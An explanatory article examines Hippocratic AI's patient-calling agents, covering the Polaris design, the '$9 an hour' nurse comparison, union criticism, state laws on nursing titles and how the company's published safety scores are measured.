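# Hippocratic AI's safety claims: the criticism, and the replies of Subhabrata Mukherjee and the company

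## The company, its system and the claims in dispute

Hippocratic AI is an American company that sells AI care agents, software that talks with patients by voice, usually over the telephone, on behalf of a hospital or insurer. Munjal Shah, the chief executive, started it in 2023. According to Contrary Research, which profiles private companies, the co-founders include Vishal Parikh, now chief product officer; the physician Meenesh Bhimani, now chief medical officer; and Subhabrata Mukherjee, the chief science officer. The company's name alludes to the physician's oath. Shah told MedCity News (2023) that he had set no launch date because he could not claim to care about safety and then announce a timeline.

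By January 2026 the company was working with more than 50 health systems, insurers and life-sciences firms, according to an announcement from the consulting firm BCG (2026). Hippocratic AI lists Cleveland Clinic, Northwestern Medicine, Cigna Healthcare, Centene and Pfizer on its website, and says it has raised $444 million. Much of the work consists of calls that staff have no time to make. In a white paper, Hippocratic AI (2026) described an agent that got back in touch with 249 patients of one health system, one of whom turned out to have cancer and began treatment. The same product was used at another health system, where an agent persuaded 464 patients to move their specialty prescriptions back to the in-house pharmacy, which was worth $1.5 million in recurring margin.

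Mukherjee runs the company's research. He holds a doctorate from the Max Planck Institute and came from Microsoft Research. According to Hippocratic AI's leadership page, he led work there on models including Orca, a small language model trained on explanations written by the larger GPT-4. He is the lead author of the two papers that describe the company's system, Polaris. *Polaris* (Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues, 2024) sets out the original design. *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the fourth version and on results from live use.

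### A heart-failure call

The 2024 paper includes a simplified script for a check-in with a patient who has congestive heart failure, a condition in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid collects in the body. Nurses and patient actors worked from such scripts in the simulated calls on which the company trained its models. The call goes roughly like this:

1. The agent confirms the patient's name and date of birth.
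2. It goes through the patient's current medicines, with the dose of each.
3. It reviews the patient's diet and explains the low-sodium diet and, if necessary, limits on fluids.
4. It asks about new or worsening breathlessness, chest pain, dry cough, and swelling in the feet, ankles, legs or stomach.
5. It asks the patient to step on the scales daily. Patients who already do so get a further question: have they gained more than 2 pounds in a day, or 5 in a week?
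6. It asks whether the patient now needs more pillows at night, since fluid in the lungs makes it hard to lie flat.
7. It tells the patient that they have just done a simple heart-failure assessment, encourages them to repeat it at home every day, and coaches them on physical activity.

In real calls, which often last more than 20 minutes, patients stray from this order to talk about gardening, parking or a grandchild. One specialist model therefore tracks which parts of the script are complete, and also determines when to end the call. Patients also describe symptoms indirectly. If someone mentions that their shoes no longer fit, Mukherjee and colleagues want the system to connect the remark with swollen ankles, then fluid retention, then worsening heart failure.

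### One model speaks, others check

Polaris consists of many large language models working at once, an arrangement the company calls a constellation. One main model composes everything the patient hears. Specialist models run alongside it, each with one task, such as checking medicines, reading laboratory values, or judging whether the call needs a human.

Mukherjee and colleagues illustrate the medicines step with a patient who says she takes digoxin every morning, but sometimes cannot remember whether she took it and might take another to be safe. Digoxin is a heart drug whose toxic dose is close to its useful dose. Speech-recognition software turns her words into text. A detector model, which runs at every turn of the conversation, picks out the drug's name and what she said about it. An evaluator model then compares her account with her health record, which lists 125 micrograms once a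 day, and classifies the reported dose as correct, high or low.

Here the result is that she may be taking too much. Ordinary program code turns that finding into a short instruction, with the right dose and a direction to educate the patient, and inserts it into the main model's prompt (the text from which the model generates its next reply). The patient hears only the model's reply, which is that she should take one tablet a day and that taking more could cause side effects, followed by a question about how many she is taking now. In a more dangerous example, a patient reports taking 800 milligrams of ibuprofen six times a day, well over the 3,200-milligram limit in the system's reference data. The inserted instruction then calls for human intervention, and the agent offers to connect the patient to a nurse.

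The company chose this design so that a specialist should still catch what the main model misses. Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) call any single model, however capable, a single point of failure, and want components that can "catch each other's misses". Parikh (2026), in *Why a Frontier Model Isn’t Enough*, gives the arithmetic. A model that is 98% accurate on each of ten reasoning steps gets all ten right less than 82% of the time. If the main model misses 3 dosing errors in 100, a specialist misses 1 in 100, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same error only about 3 times in 10,000.

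Parikh concedes that a second model simply asked whether the first made a mistake faces the same problem and has the same error rate, so a useful checker needs either a narrower question or more computing time. The specialist models do have narrower questions, but they work from the same transcript as the main model. If the speech software mishears a drug's name, both may reason correctly from the wrong word. In the company's audits of real conversations, reported in the 2026 paper, medication errors fell from 3.1% with the main model alone to 0.01% with the full constellation, while the error rate for recognizing medical speech was 7.3% in both set-ups. To deal with mishearing, the company uses a separate mechanism that asks the patient a pointed follow-up question when a word seems doubtful. Clarification errors also fell with the full constellation, from 7.8% to 2.0%, though proportionally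 much less than medication errors did.

In the procedure Mukherjee and colleagues described in 2024, the specialists send their findings before the main model writes its reply, and no later step checks the reply before the patient hears it. Some specialists run in the background, and their findings arrive a turn late. The early design therefore worked largely by giving the main model instructions and relying on it to follow them. The 2026 version adds verifiers that can pause the system before sensitive actions, and checks that confirm, for instance, that an appointment is in the hospital's calendar.

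### Polaris 6 and what the totals count

Polaris has grown quickly. The 2024 system had just over a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside its models. Shah later described a version to NVIDIA, the chip maker, as 22 models, with one very large model that talks and 21 that supervise it. Hippocratic AI (2026) announced Polaris 6 Ultra on November 2, 2026. According to Pennic (2026), in *Hippocratic AI Unveils Polaris 6 Ultra to Deliver Real-Time Bedside Intuition*, the system has a main model of 671 billion parameters, 30 specialist supervisors and 142 monitors that watch live calls, for a total of 7.4 trillion parameters. Simplify's *Hippocratic AI*, a company profile on a jobs site, lists smaller versions named Pro, Flash and Nano. The safety scores on the company's home page are for Polaris 6 Ultra.

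The company's usage figures are harder to follow because it publishes three kinds of total. Patient calls are telephone calls to or from real patients. In test calls, licensed clinicians recruited by the company play the patient and grade the agent's advice. The total for "interactions" is the largest and the vaguest.

| Published | Interactions | Patient calls | Test calls | Clinicians testing |
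|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | not given | 1.85 million | 307,038 | 6,234 |
| April 2026 | over 115 million | over 10 million | over 500,000 | over 7,000 |
| November 2026 | over 323 million | not given | over 775,000 | over 7,700 |

The March 2025 row comes from Hippocratic AI's announcement of Polaris 3.0, the April 2026 row from the second Polaris paper, and the November 2026 row from the company's website. Only the April row gives all three totals. Its interactions outnumber its patient calls by more than ten to one, so an interaction does not seem to be a whole call. The abstract gives both numbers without defining either term. Press coverage has blurred the difference further, with Pennic calling the 323 million interactions "conversations". Figures also differ within the company. Parikh attributes 180 million interactions to the April paper, which gives 115 million.

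The company reports on its website that more than 31,000 patients have been passed to nursing care. That is about one for every 10,000 interactions, based on a total of 323 million. But Mukherjee and colleagues give an escalation rate of 0.77% of connected calls for August 2025, or about one in 130, counting both immediate transfers and calls marked for human review within 24 hours. The two figures measure different things, and the first makes handovers look far rarer than they are on connected calls.

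Not every call leads to a completed conversation. At WellSpan Health, a hospital system in Pennsylvania and Maryland, an agent named Ana had normal mammogram results to deliver to 11,000 patients. It reached 5,019 of them, and 2,734 completed the conversation.

### Three safety claims

Safety is both the company's promise to patients and its main selling point. Fierce Healthcare's *Hippocratic AI lands $126M series C to expand patient-facing AI agents* describes safety as a competitive moat. The company's case for its safety rests mainly on three claims.

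- The agents keep to non-diagnostic work, meaning tasks such as reminders, check-ins and education that do not name an illness or decide a treatment. The 2024 paper calls these tasks "low risk". In a short statement on its website, Hippocratic AI says that its agents neither diagnose nor prescribe.
- Clinicians have tested what the agents actually say. The 2024 paper reported on more than 1,100 nurses and 130 physicians who posed as patients, and the programme has grown since. In Hippocratic AI's *Built For Trust*, the company contrasts this with rivals that rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.
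- A human takes over when the situation calls for one. The company calls this escalation.

The claims depend on one another. Limiting the agents to low-risk work makes a given error rate easier to accept, and escalation is supposed to handle anything outside that limit. The heart-failure script shows how much depends on the limit. The agent doesn't diagnose new diseases or change prescriptions, but it does ask about the warning signs of worsening heart failure, and the exercise is called an assessment in the script. If the agent misses one of those signs, a nurse may never hear about it.

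The company's home page adds a broader claim, "zero" incidents of harm since the company began, with no definition of harm beside it.

### Who has answered the critics

Nurses' unions, researchers and commentators have objected to all of this, and to the $9 hourly rate the company once advertised for its agents. Most of the known replies come from Shah or from the company. In *Hippocratic AI’s Munjal Shah on Building Safe AI*, an episode of the physicians' podcast NEJM AI Grand Rounds, Shah refuses to call an AI agent a nurse and describes a use connected with hospice care in which the technology gave families less emotional support than they needed. But Hippocratic AI did not grant the Associated Press's interview requests for an early 2025 story on nurses' opposition, according to the copy of the story in Value The Markets, *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*.

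Mukherjee has no known published reply to a nurses' union or to any named critic. His public record consists mostly of papers, talks and product announcements. In the company post *Polaris 4*, Mukherjee (2025) claimed that the system makes no error 99.9% of the time and is safer than the average clinician doing the same tasks. He also wrote that fewer than 1% of calls need escalation. He mentions no objection to these claims. Shah and Mukherjee (2025) gave an invited talk at a workshop on generative AI for health at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference; the public listing has no abstract. Hippocratic AI says on its blog that The Economist featured Mukherjee in a report called *The Agentic AI Advantage*, and recommends the report as an account of how effective the product is.

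Mukherjee comes closest to answering the criticism about jobs when he argues that AI can relieve staff shortages. The summary of his conference talk, *Building the first Safety-focused Conversational AI for Healthcare*, cites a World Health Organization forecast that the world will be short of 10 million health workers by 2030, and presents AI, working alongside human staff, as the way to close the gap. The 2024 paper makes a similar case for the United States and calls the idea "super-staffing", in which the agents take the routine calls and clinicians keep the work that needs their training. Neither text is addressed to a critic, and the paper came out before much of the criticism, so both are evidence of what Mukherjee and his co-authors think the technology is for, but not of how he would answer a nurse who thinks it will take her job.

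## Calling software a nurse and pricing it against one

Most of the argument about jobs goes back to March 18, 2024, when Hippocratic AI announced a partnership with NVIDIA at NVIDIA's developer conference. NVIDIA was to help the agents reply faster. Hippocratic AI (2024) called this "empathy inference" because people in its tests warmed to an agent that answered sooner. Among nurses playing patients, 80.1% felt comfortable confiding in the agent when replies took over three seconds, and 88.9% when they took 2.2 seconds. NVIDIA (2024) listed the agents' tasks as scheduling appointments, preparing patients for operations and following up after discharge.

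The press focused more on the price. According to Gizmodo's *Nvidia Wants to Replace Nurses With AI for $9 an Hour* (2024), Hippocratic AI's website compared a human nurse at $90 an hour with an AI agent at $9. In a demonstration video, an agent named Rachel told a patient how to take penicillin and promised to report back to her doctor.

The price was still on the website in July 2024, when the linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute reviewed it on their podcast. In *Chatbots Aren't Nurses*, Bender and Hanna (2024) described a page of cards, each with a face, a first name and a job. "Linda", pictured in scrubs, handled discharge after heart failure. Her card showed a "rating by nurses" of 83%, with no explanation of what the nurses had rated, and an estimated cost of less than $9 an hour. According to a footnote, this was the lowest price available once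 testing was complete.

The company had dropped that language by early 2025, according to the Associated Press story as it ran in the Indianapolis Business Journal. It seems to have kept the price longer. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, lists a price of $9 per agent-hour in a profile written after Hippocratic opened its agent app store in January 2025. Shah also gave that figure in an undated Fixing Healthcare interview, *AI vs. healthcare's staffing crisis with Hippocratic's CEO*.

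### What the hourly figures count

Coverage of the episode mixes prices, wages and running costs. Popular Science's *Silicon Valley wants to deploy AI nursebots to handle your care* compared the company's $90 figure with the official average hourly wage for registered nurses, $38.74 in 2022. The lowest figure comes from the business site EnvZone, in a profile based on Shah's podcast interviews.

| Amount per hour | What it measures | What it leaves out |
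|---|---|---|
| About 18 cents | Running a language model with voice, according to EnvZone | Development, testing, staff and profit |
| $9 | The company's charge for time an agent spends with patients | The hospital's own work on scripts, oversight and transferred calls |
| $38.74 | Average pay of a US registered nurse in 2022 | Benefits, overheads and the time between calls |
| $90 | The company's figure for a human nurse | Unclear, since the press reports give no breakdown |

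Measured against the average wage, the agent costs about a quarter as much as a nurse. The company's comparison made it a tenth.

The $90 could be defended on the grounds that a hospital pays a nurse for the whole shift, but pays for an agent only while it is talking to patients. A nurse earning $38.74 an hour would cost $90 per hour of conversation if she spent about 26 minutes of each hour on the phone. The company's own figures from WellSpan Health suggest that call-centre staff talk more than that. Mukherjee and colleagues equate 850 hours of talk a week with the work of 28 full-time specialists, or about 30 hours each. At that rate, a nurse earning the average wage for a 40-hour week would cost about $51 per hour of conversation. Benefits and overheads would raise this, perhaps by a lot, but Gizmodo reported the $90 as a salary, which would be more than twice the average.

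Bender objected to any hourly rate, on the grounds that nobody pays for a drug-interaction database by the hour and that doing so treats software as a worker. That seems the weaker complaint, since telephone services commonly bill by time. Michelle Mahon, director of nursing practice at National Nurses United, was the guest on the episode and objected to the comparison itself. She was responding to a Forbes article by the physician Robert Pearl, who had put the $9 next to a median nurse's wage of $39.05 and the agents' scores on three medication tasks. Mahon said this "completely erases everything else that nurses do". An hour of a nurse's time buys those three tasks and any others that come up, so the two prices are for different things. (Pearl is also a host of Fixing Healthcare, where Shah repeated the $9.)

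### The union's objections

National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, had argued against hospital AI before the advertisement appeared. Bonnie Castillo, then the union's executive director, told senators in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023) that employers were using the technology to replace registered nurses with "lower cost staff following algorithmic instructions". By deskilling, she meant that employers break nursing into separate, routine tasks so that they no longer need someone with a nurse's education to do the work.

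In the Associated Press story, which opens with one of Hippocratic AI's agents, Mahon made the charge more broadly: "The entire ecosystem is designed to automate, de-skill and ultimately replace caregivers." Cathy Kennedy, a nurse at Kaiser Permanente for more than 40 years and a leader of the union and its California affiliate, spoke out when nurses demonstrated outside Kaiser in April 2024. She said that patients should not be guinea pigs and that "no nurse should be replaced by a robot", according to 404 Media's *Nurses Protest 'Deeply Troubling' Use of AI in Hospitals*. Two years later, Kennedy asked who would be there for patients when the lights went out. "It's not going to be your virtual nurse," she told Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*.

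The union also argues that software misses what a nurse notices at the bedside, such as the smell of a patient's breath or a change in skin tone. In an example from the Associated Press, a computer in a Nevada emergency room flagged a patient for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hospital protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluid. The nurse, Adam Hart, realized that the patient was on dialysis and that the fluid could be harmful. His supervisor told him to follow the protocol anyway, and the patient got a slower infusion only because a physician stepped in.

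Much of this evidence concerns hospital-ward alarms and predictions, which Hippocratic AI doesn't sell, and a nurse on the telephone can't smell a patient's breath either. Mahon's remarks to Bender and Hanna are more relevant to the company's product. She said that patients often don't know the right word for what is wrong, and that a nurse works out what they mean. She imagined someone who starts bleeding the night before a procedure, doesn't know whether to go to hospital, and mistakes the agent for a person. Mukherjee and his co-authors also worry about patients not knowing the right word, as their example of the patient whose shoes no longer fit shows.

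The union doesn't reject AI outright. Castillo asked for a legal right to bargain over whether employers adopt it, and for employers to prove it is safe before using it on patients. To address overwork, the union would prefer a legal limit on the number of patients per nurse. Other parts of the profession are friendlier to AI. *AI in Play*, an episode of the podcast See You Now, which is made with the American Nurses Association and Johnson & Johnson, presents the future of care as "teamwork between humans and technology".

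The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, took up the labour question in 2026. In *Expanding our AI and Healthcare Portfolio*, Katie Wells (2026) described Hippocratic AI as a venture-backed firm "riding on the premise that AI can effectively replace nurses". Wells also warned that tools sold as savings may raise a hospital's costs, because it takes labour to install them and the hospital must then pay for subscriptions. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) drew on focus groups with nurses and opened with a composite character, Susan, who deals with at least eight kinds of AI in one night shift. An elderly man throws his shoe at one of them, an "AI nurse" for discharging patients, because it can't understand his accent. The three products that Wells and Park studied in depth handle scheduling, patient monitoring and charting, so their report is better evidence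 about AI's effect on nurses' work in general than about Hippocratic AI's calls.

### Testing the argument for super-staffing

Shah responds to the charge that the software would replace nurses by proposing "super-staffing", which he describes as "massively overstaffing the system in a way we've never done it before". In the fullest account, from EnvZone, an agent could call every patient soon after they start a new medicine to ask about side effects, which hospitals rarely do because they lack the staff and the budget. It could also regularly call the millions of people with several chronic diseases, few of whom hear from a nurse now. Shah told Fixing Healthcare that missed blood-pressure monitoring contributed to his mother's heart failure. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm that has invested in the company, used the term in the title of a podcast episode, *Super Staffing in Healthcare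 with Munjal Shah* (Shah, Yoo and colleagues, 2025).

As a reply to nurses, the argument needs three premises:

- Nurses are scarce, and hospitals can't hire enough of them.
- Many conversations with patients can be separated from nursing judgment.
- The time saved goes back to patients.

Estimates of the nursing shortage vary so much that they can hardly be measuring the same thing. In 2023 Shah said there were 3 million nurses and a need for 900,000 more. A Contrary Research profile gives both a deficit of over 500,000 registered nurses in 2025 and a predicted shortage of 63,000 by 2030. Wells and Park call the shortage a myth and begin their case with the growth of healthcare employment, but employers can hire rapidly during a shortage.

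Castillo was more specific, citing a 2017 federal projection that all but a handful of states would have enough nurses and counting 1.2 million people with active licences who were not working as registered nurses. In her view, hospitals lack only nurses willing to accept the conditions. The projection predates the pandemic, when by one estimate more than 100,000 nurses left the workforce, but those departures fit her explanation as well as they fit Shah's. The commentator Thomas Dinsmore accepts that there is a shortage, but argues in *No Bots Please* that better pay and conditions would end it and that the company is really offering to cut costs.

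Both sides can agree that many wards are short of nurses, but they disagree about the remedy. A shortage of willing workers is a reason to improve the job before automating parts of it. Shah's strongest examples, however, don't depend on a shortage. Even if every licensed nurse returned to work, few hospitals would pay one to call each patient who starts a new pill. There is no nurse to replace in such jobs, and Hippocratic AI now features a clip of Shah on its home page titled "Healthcare AI works best on jobs no one thought to do".

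Shah wants each agent to be narrow because "we can't test a broad thing", as he said in MedCity News' *Hippocratic AI CEO* (2023). This is sensible engineering, but it is also close to the division of nursing into tasks that Castillo had warned about. She objects that every contact between a nurse and a patient includes an assessment, whatever its official purpose.

Some of the work at WellSpan clearly passes the test. Its agent, Ana, first answered questions about opening hours, directions and parking in the primary-care call centres, then moved on to booking routine and acute appointments. Acute bookings are a less clear case, because someone has to notice when a caller shouldn't wait for an appointment. In a separate pilot, Ana coached patients through preparing for a colonoscopy. Of the 1,627 who had opted in, 30.8% completed full conversations. The 460 who rated the service put their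 likelihood of recommending it at 8.65 out of 10 on average, which suggests that people who stay on the line like it. The rating is weak evidence of what the other patients thought, and it doesn't show whether a nurse would have noticed more.

Whether a chatbot is suitable may also depend on the patient. Roschelle Fritz, of the nursing school at the University of California, Davis, told the Associated Press that much of American healthcare goes to the very sick, and questioned whether chatbots suit them. Nursing experts quoted in the same story expected such programs to work for people who are fairly healthy and take charge of their own care.

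Shah himself has given a reason to doubt that saving nurses' time will lead to more care. He dismisses software that saves doctors 10% of their time because, he says, they will rightly spend that time with their children and see no more patients. Saved time becomes care only if someone decides to use it that way. For nurses, the hospital makes that decision, and 404 Media reports that the union fears hospitals will use the time to give each nurse more patients.

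The best available evidence is from WellSpan's primary-care call centres, which were short-staffed and covered only half of the system's practices. Mukherjee and colleagues report that coverage reached 100% after WellSpan introduced Ana, that Ana handled more than half of the appointments booked by phone, and that fewer than 3% of patients refused to talk to it. The call centres managed twice the workload "without additional human staffing".

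This can be read as added capacity, since half the practices gained coverage they hadn't had, and Mukherjee and colleagues mention no lost jobs. It can also be read as avoided hiring, since they equate the agent's work to 28 full-time jobs, which WellSpan didn't have to fill. Both can be true, and telling how much of each took place would require staff numbers before and after, the vacancies WellSpan would otherwise have filled, and a record of how employees spent their time. The paper's account of the call centres includes none of these, beyond the statement that staff were free for complex calls. Mukherjee and colleagues report that "staff productivity" doubled, but they count the agent's calls as the staff's output. The 28 jobs are also those of call-centre specialists, so the result doesn't show what happens to nurses.

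A customer of Qventus, a rival of Hippocratic AI, is more open about using an agent to save on labor. The University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences uses a Qventus agent to call several hundred surgical patients during the two hours of the evening when they answer the phone. Joseph Sanford, who runs its health IT, told the Associated Press that he didn't want to pay staff overtime to make the calls. Patients get their calls, and nurses or clerks lose some paid hours they might or might not have wanted.

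### From "an actual nurse" to "never replace"

Hippocratic AI now says in its publicity that its agents "support — and never replace — clinical teams". Mukherjee and colleagues write that AI can improve care by "augmenting rather than replacing human clinicians". Shah made the same point on Fixing Healthcare. In November 2026 the hosts of NEJM AI Grand Rounds presented Shah's refusal to call an agent a nurse as one of the limits he sets on the technology.

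Shah spoke differently in October 2023. "Why don't you build an actual nurse for them?" he asked in the MedCity News interview, and he listed the products he had in mind: a colonoscopy preoperative nurse, a knee-replacement nurse, and a chronic-care nurse for heart failure. He thought the country lacked 900,000 nurses, and said, "Great. I'll give you the 900,000." Shah was talking about filling vacancies, but nurses had reason to hear a plan to replace them.

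For a time, the company promoted its agents both as a replacement for nurses and as a way to augment staff. Its press release of March 18, 2024 said that customers use the agents "to augment their human staff", and in the same week reporters found the $90 comparison on its website. The company has since dropped the price comparison from its advertising, and Shah's vocabulary has changed, but some of its supporters have kept using the word "nurse". Health Tech Builders' *Superstaffing with Hippocratic AI*, a newsletter post promoting the Andreessen Horowitz episode, looked forward to "an abundant supply of AI nurses".

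The promise to "never replace" nurses also depends on Hippocratic AI's customers, who decide how many nurses to employ. The company can design its agents to work alongside nurses, but none of these statements mentions a contract term that would stop a hospital from cutting posts. The 2026 paper is Mukherjee's closest reply, but its claim that the agents augment nurses rests on results such as WellSpan's, which do not settle whether the agents replace them.

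### Laws on the title

Mahon pointed out in 2024 that "nurse" is a controlled title, which only people with certain qualifications may use. Bender noticed that the company seemed to avoid this restriction on its website by calling each product a "genAI healthcare agent" and then giving it a specialty that sounded like a nurse's post. Mahon thought the company was "very clearly evading" the rule.

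Two states have since extended their laws on professional titles to cover AI. Oregon's HB 2748, passed in 2025, bars a "nonhuman entity", including an AI agent, from using listed nursing titles such as registered nurse or nurse practitioner. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, is broader. California already banned people from using words that falsely imply a health licence, and the new law lets licensing boards enforce those bans against companies that develop or deploy AI. It covers both advertising and the system's output, and it also bans any term, letter or phrase implying that the AI's care or advice comes from a licensed human.

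An agent that introduced itself as a registered nurse would break both laws. It is less clear whether the "Linda" card would. "Healthcare agent" and "CHF discharge" (for congestive heart failure) are not nursing titles, so Oregon's list would probably not cover them. In California, a board could argue that the whole card implied a licensed human, but the law refers to words and letters, and much of that impression came from a picture of a woman in scrubs. The company had dropped its price language before either law passed.

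Neither law deals with the union's main complaints. They don't limit which tasks an agent may take on, what a company may charge for it or how many nurses a hospital must employ. Medical-device approval and liability fall under other rules. Under these two laws, a hospital in Portland or Los Angeles could have agents make every call its nurses now make, as long as it was careful about what it called the agents.

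## What the safety scores measure

A hospital deciding whether to let agents make those calls needs to know how often the agents' advice is wrong. The public figures come mainly from Hippocratic AI's test calls. Mukherjee cited the best-known one, a 99.9% no-error rate for Polaris 4, when he called it safer than the average clinician. The clinicians' side of that comparison is based on grades that 60 nurses gave in a study from early 2024.

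### Nurses playing patients

For that study, Mukherjee and colleagues checked the licences of their 1,100 nurses and 130 physicians and gave them patients to play, each with a medical background and a reason for the call. The testers could add details from patients they had known. They knew the caller was an AI system still in development. Afterwards they reported in a survey, among other things, whether the advice was free of errors or contained one that might lead to no harm, minor harm, severe harm or death.

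The results cover about 3,475 conversations. The company left out testers whose first conversations lasted fewer than twenty turns, or about four minutes. That would remove careless testers, but it could also remove calls that broke down early.

Nurses found nothing incorrect in 96.94% of Polaris's calls, and physicians in 96.20%. Nurses judged that 0.04% of calls carried a risk of severe harm, and physicians 0.15%. Each of these severe-harm rates probably reflects a single call, since one call in about 2,800 and one in about 685 would produce them, and 2,800 and 685 add up to roughly the published total number of calls.

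For comparison, Mukherjee and colleagues randomly picked 60 of the nurses to also take calls from human nurses, who had the same patient background and goals for the call. The 60 found nothing incorrect in 81.16% of these calls, a harmless error in 14.72%, a risk of minor harm in 4.12%, and nothing worse. Physicians didn't grade the human nurses.

The paper's account of the comparison gives neither the number of these calls nor the number of nurses who made them. If each of the 60 testers took five calls, there would be 300, too few to reveal an error that happens once in 685. If only a few nurses made the calls, the 81.16% score may not hold for nurses in general. The testers may also have been strict. They said the caller was as effective as a nurse in 87.34% of the calls from actual nurses and 85.66% of the calls from Polaris.

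The claim that Polaris beats nurses at catching overdoses comes from a separate test in the same paper. The researchers took a snippet of conversation and added a last line in which the patient reports taking a certain amount of a non-prescription drug. In one case, the patient takes 100 milligrams of doxylamine, an antihistamine sleep aid, when the recommended limit is 75. The system gave a single reply, and a team of nurses marked it. Polaris got 82% of such cases right, human nurses 58% and GPT-4 38%. Nurses did worse at knowing which non-prescription products a patient's illness rules out, with 46% against 89% for Polaris. But at comparing a patient's account with the prescription on record, nurses scored 92%, Polaris 94% and GPT-4 97%.

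The nurses scored lower than Polaris on questions that depended on remembering a drug label. Polaris has label limits in its reference data, and it is unclear from the description of the test whether the nurses could look them up, as they could at work. Polaris also got 18% of the overdose cases wrong. Its score for whole calls was much higher, presumably because few of the people playing patients mentioned an overdose, so it can score well on average over calls while doing poorly in rare but dangerous situations.

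### Three stages of review

The company then turned its test calls into a standing programme called RWE-LLM. *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, a 2025 preprint, covers the 307,000 test calls that the company had counted by March of that year. The clinicians, who had 11.5 years of experience on average, tested four successive systems, an early one from before Polaris and then Polaris 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0. An error passes through up to three stages:

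1. A clinician plays a patient and flags anything in the agent's advice that seems wrong.
2. Nurses inside the company decide whether the flag is valid and how serious the error is.
3. Physicians in emergency medicine or primary care rule on the complex cases.

The company uses the confirmed errors to correct the system, and testing continues. Review makes the grades more consistent and stops one tester's misunderstanding from counting against the agent. But this review starts only after a call is flagged. The nurses at the second stage can strike out an error that a tester reported wrongly, but the published description doesn't say that anyone is assigned to search unflagged test calls for errors that testers missed, so the procedure will mostly lower the measured error rate. Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) describe later reviews of transcripts and incident reports, which could find missed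 errors, but they present these as a way to improve the system and don't connect them to the scores.

### Two scores for Polaris 1.0

The scores in the company's documents agree about the later versions and disagree about the first.

| System | Published | Correct | Wrong, no harm | Minor harm | Severe harm | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human nurses | 2024, 2026 | 81.16% | 14.72% | 4.12% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
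| Polaris, nurses' grades | 2024 | 96.94% | 1.74% | 1.28% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| Polaris, physicians' grades | 2024 | 96.20% | 2.19% | 1.46% | 0.15% | 0.00% |
| Polaris 1.0 | 2025 | 96.79% | not given | 1.32% | 0.06% | not given |
| Polaris 1.0 | 2026 | 93.23% | 4.55% | 1.83% | 0.32% | 0.06% |
| Polaris 2.0 | 2026 | 98.75% | 1.02% | 0.13% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| Polaris 3.0 | 2026 | 99.38% | 0.55% | 0.07% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
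| Polaris 4.0 | 2026 | 99.90% | 0.10% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The reported share of correct calls for Polaris 1.0 fell by 3.5 percentage points between the 2025 preprint and the 2026 paper. The reported rate of severe harm rose fivefold, and the 2026 results included a risk of death in 0.06% of calls.

The older figures come from pooling the nurses' and physicians' grades in the 2024 study, which gives 96.79% correct, 1.32% minor harm and 0.06% severe harm, exactly as in the preprint. The newer figures may come from a larger batch of test calls, but this is a guess, because the 2026 paper's sections on safety and evaluation don't explain the change. Elsewhere in the paper, Mukherjee and colleagues put severe harm in "early iterations" at 0.33% and the risk of death at 0.05%, which is close to the newer figures. The width of their confidence intervals implies roughly 13,000 calls, of which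 0.05% is six or seven.

The revision makes the company's progress look steadier. In the preprint, severe harm rose from 0.06% in Polaris 1.0 to 0.10% in Polaris 2.0 before falling to zero, but in the 2026 table it falls from version to version until it reaches zero. The revision also makes the early system look more dangerous, and patients had already talked to that system. In Hippocratic AI's *Polaris 3*, Shah attributes the 1.85 million patient calls made by March 2025 to versions 1.0 and 2.0. The company may have fixed the worst faults before patients heard them, but the table has only one row for Polaris 1.0, so readers can't tell from it whether that happened.

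Some smaller figures are also inconsistent. The preprint lists 265 physicians among its 6,234 clinicians, while the 2026 paper, citing the same preprint, lists 233 among 6,527. The 2026 table gives Polaris 3.0 a score of 99.38%, but the text gives 99.58% for the "final version" of the four in the study. A revised preprint might explain all of these differences, and they would matter little if the company published the number of calls behind each row.

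### The human baseline, two years on

The figures in the "Human Clinicians" row of the 2026 table match those in the 2024 study to the hundredth of a percent, so the company is still comparing Polaris with the calls that 60 nurses graded two years earlier. In a footnote to its claim that Polaris 4 surpasses the average clinician, the company attributes the assessment to physicians and nurses, but no physician graded a human nurse in 2024.

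It's also unclear whether the human nurses' errors went through the same review as the agent's. In the 2024 study, the company's clinical team checked every call that a tester flagged, but Mukherjee and colleagues don't say whether this included calls with human nurses, or whether the checks changed any grades. If the 81.16% comes from the testers' raw grades and the 99.9% is the score after two further stages of review, the review accounts for part of the gap. It probably doesn't account for all of it, since Polaris was already almost 16 points ahead in 2024, when both scores came from the same survey.

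The table shows no advantage for Polaris over human nurses on the most serious errors. The nurses have a rate of 0.00%, the lowest possible, for both severe harm and death. Polaris 1.0 and 2.0 did worse, and the next two versions matched the nurses. Polaris 4's advantage is entirely in harmless and minor errors. The nurses' zeros come from a sample that may have been too small to include a severe error.

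Mukherjee and colleagues give the 99.9% figure as a rate "across all connected calls", and their abstract links it to more than 10 million calls with real patients. Many such calls are about parking or booking an appointment and give the agent little chance to offer wrong medical advice, whereas the nurses in the 2024 study were making clinical calls. The 2026 paper describes the tasks as equivalent but gives no breakdown of the calls that would let readers check this.

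### What a zero can hide

A system that makes no severe errors in a test may still make them at a low rate in use. The rule of three, a standard statistical result, shows how high that rate could be. If the true rate is *p* per call, the chance that *n* independent calls contain no severe error is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, or about e<sup>−*pn*</sup>. This chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3, so *n* calls without a severe error give 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*.

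The company hasn't said how many calls each version's score is based on. For the "final version" in the RWE-LLM study, however, the 2026 paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 99.53% to 99.63% correct, which implies about 64,000 calls. The rate of severe errors could then be as high as one in 21,000. At that rate, the agent would give advice that risked severe harm in about 470 of every 10 million patient calls.

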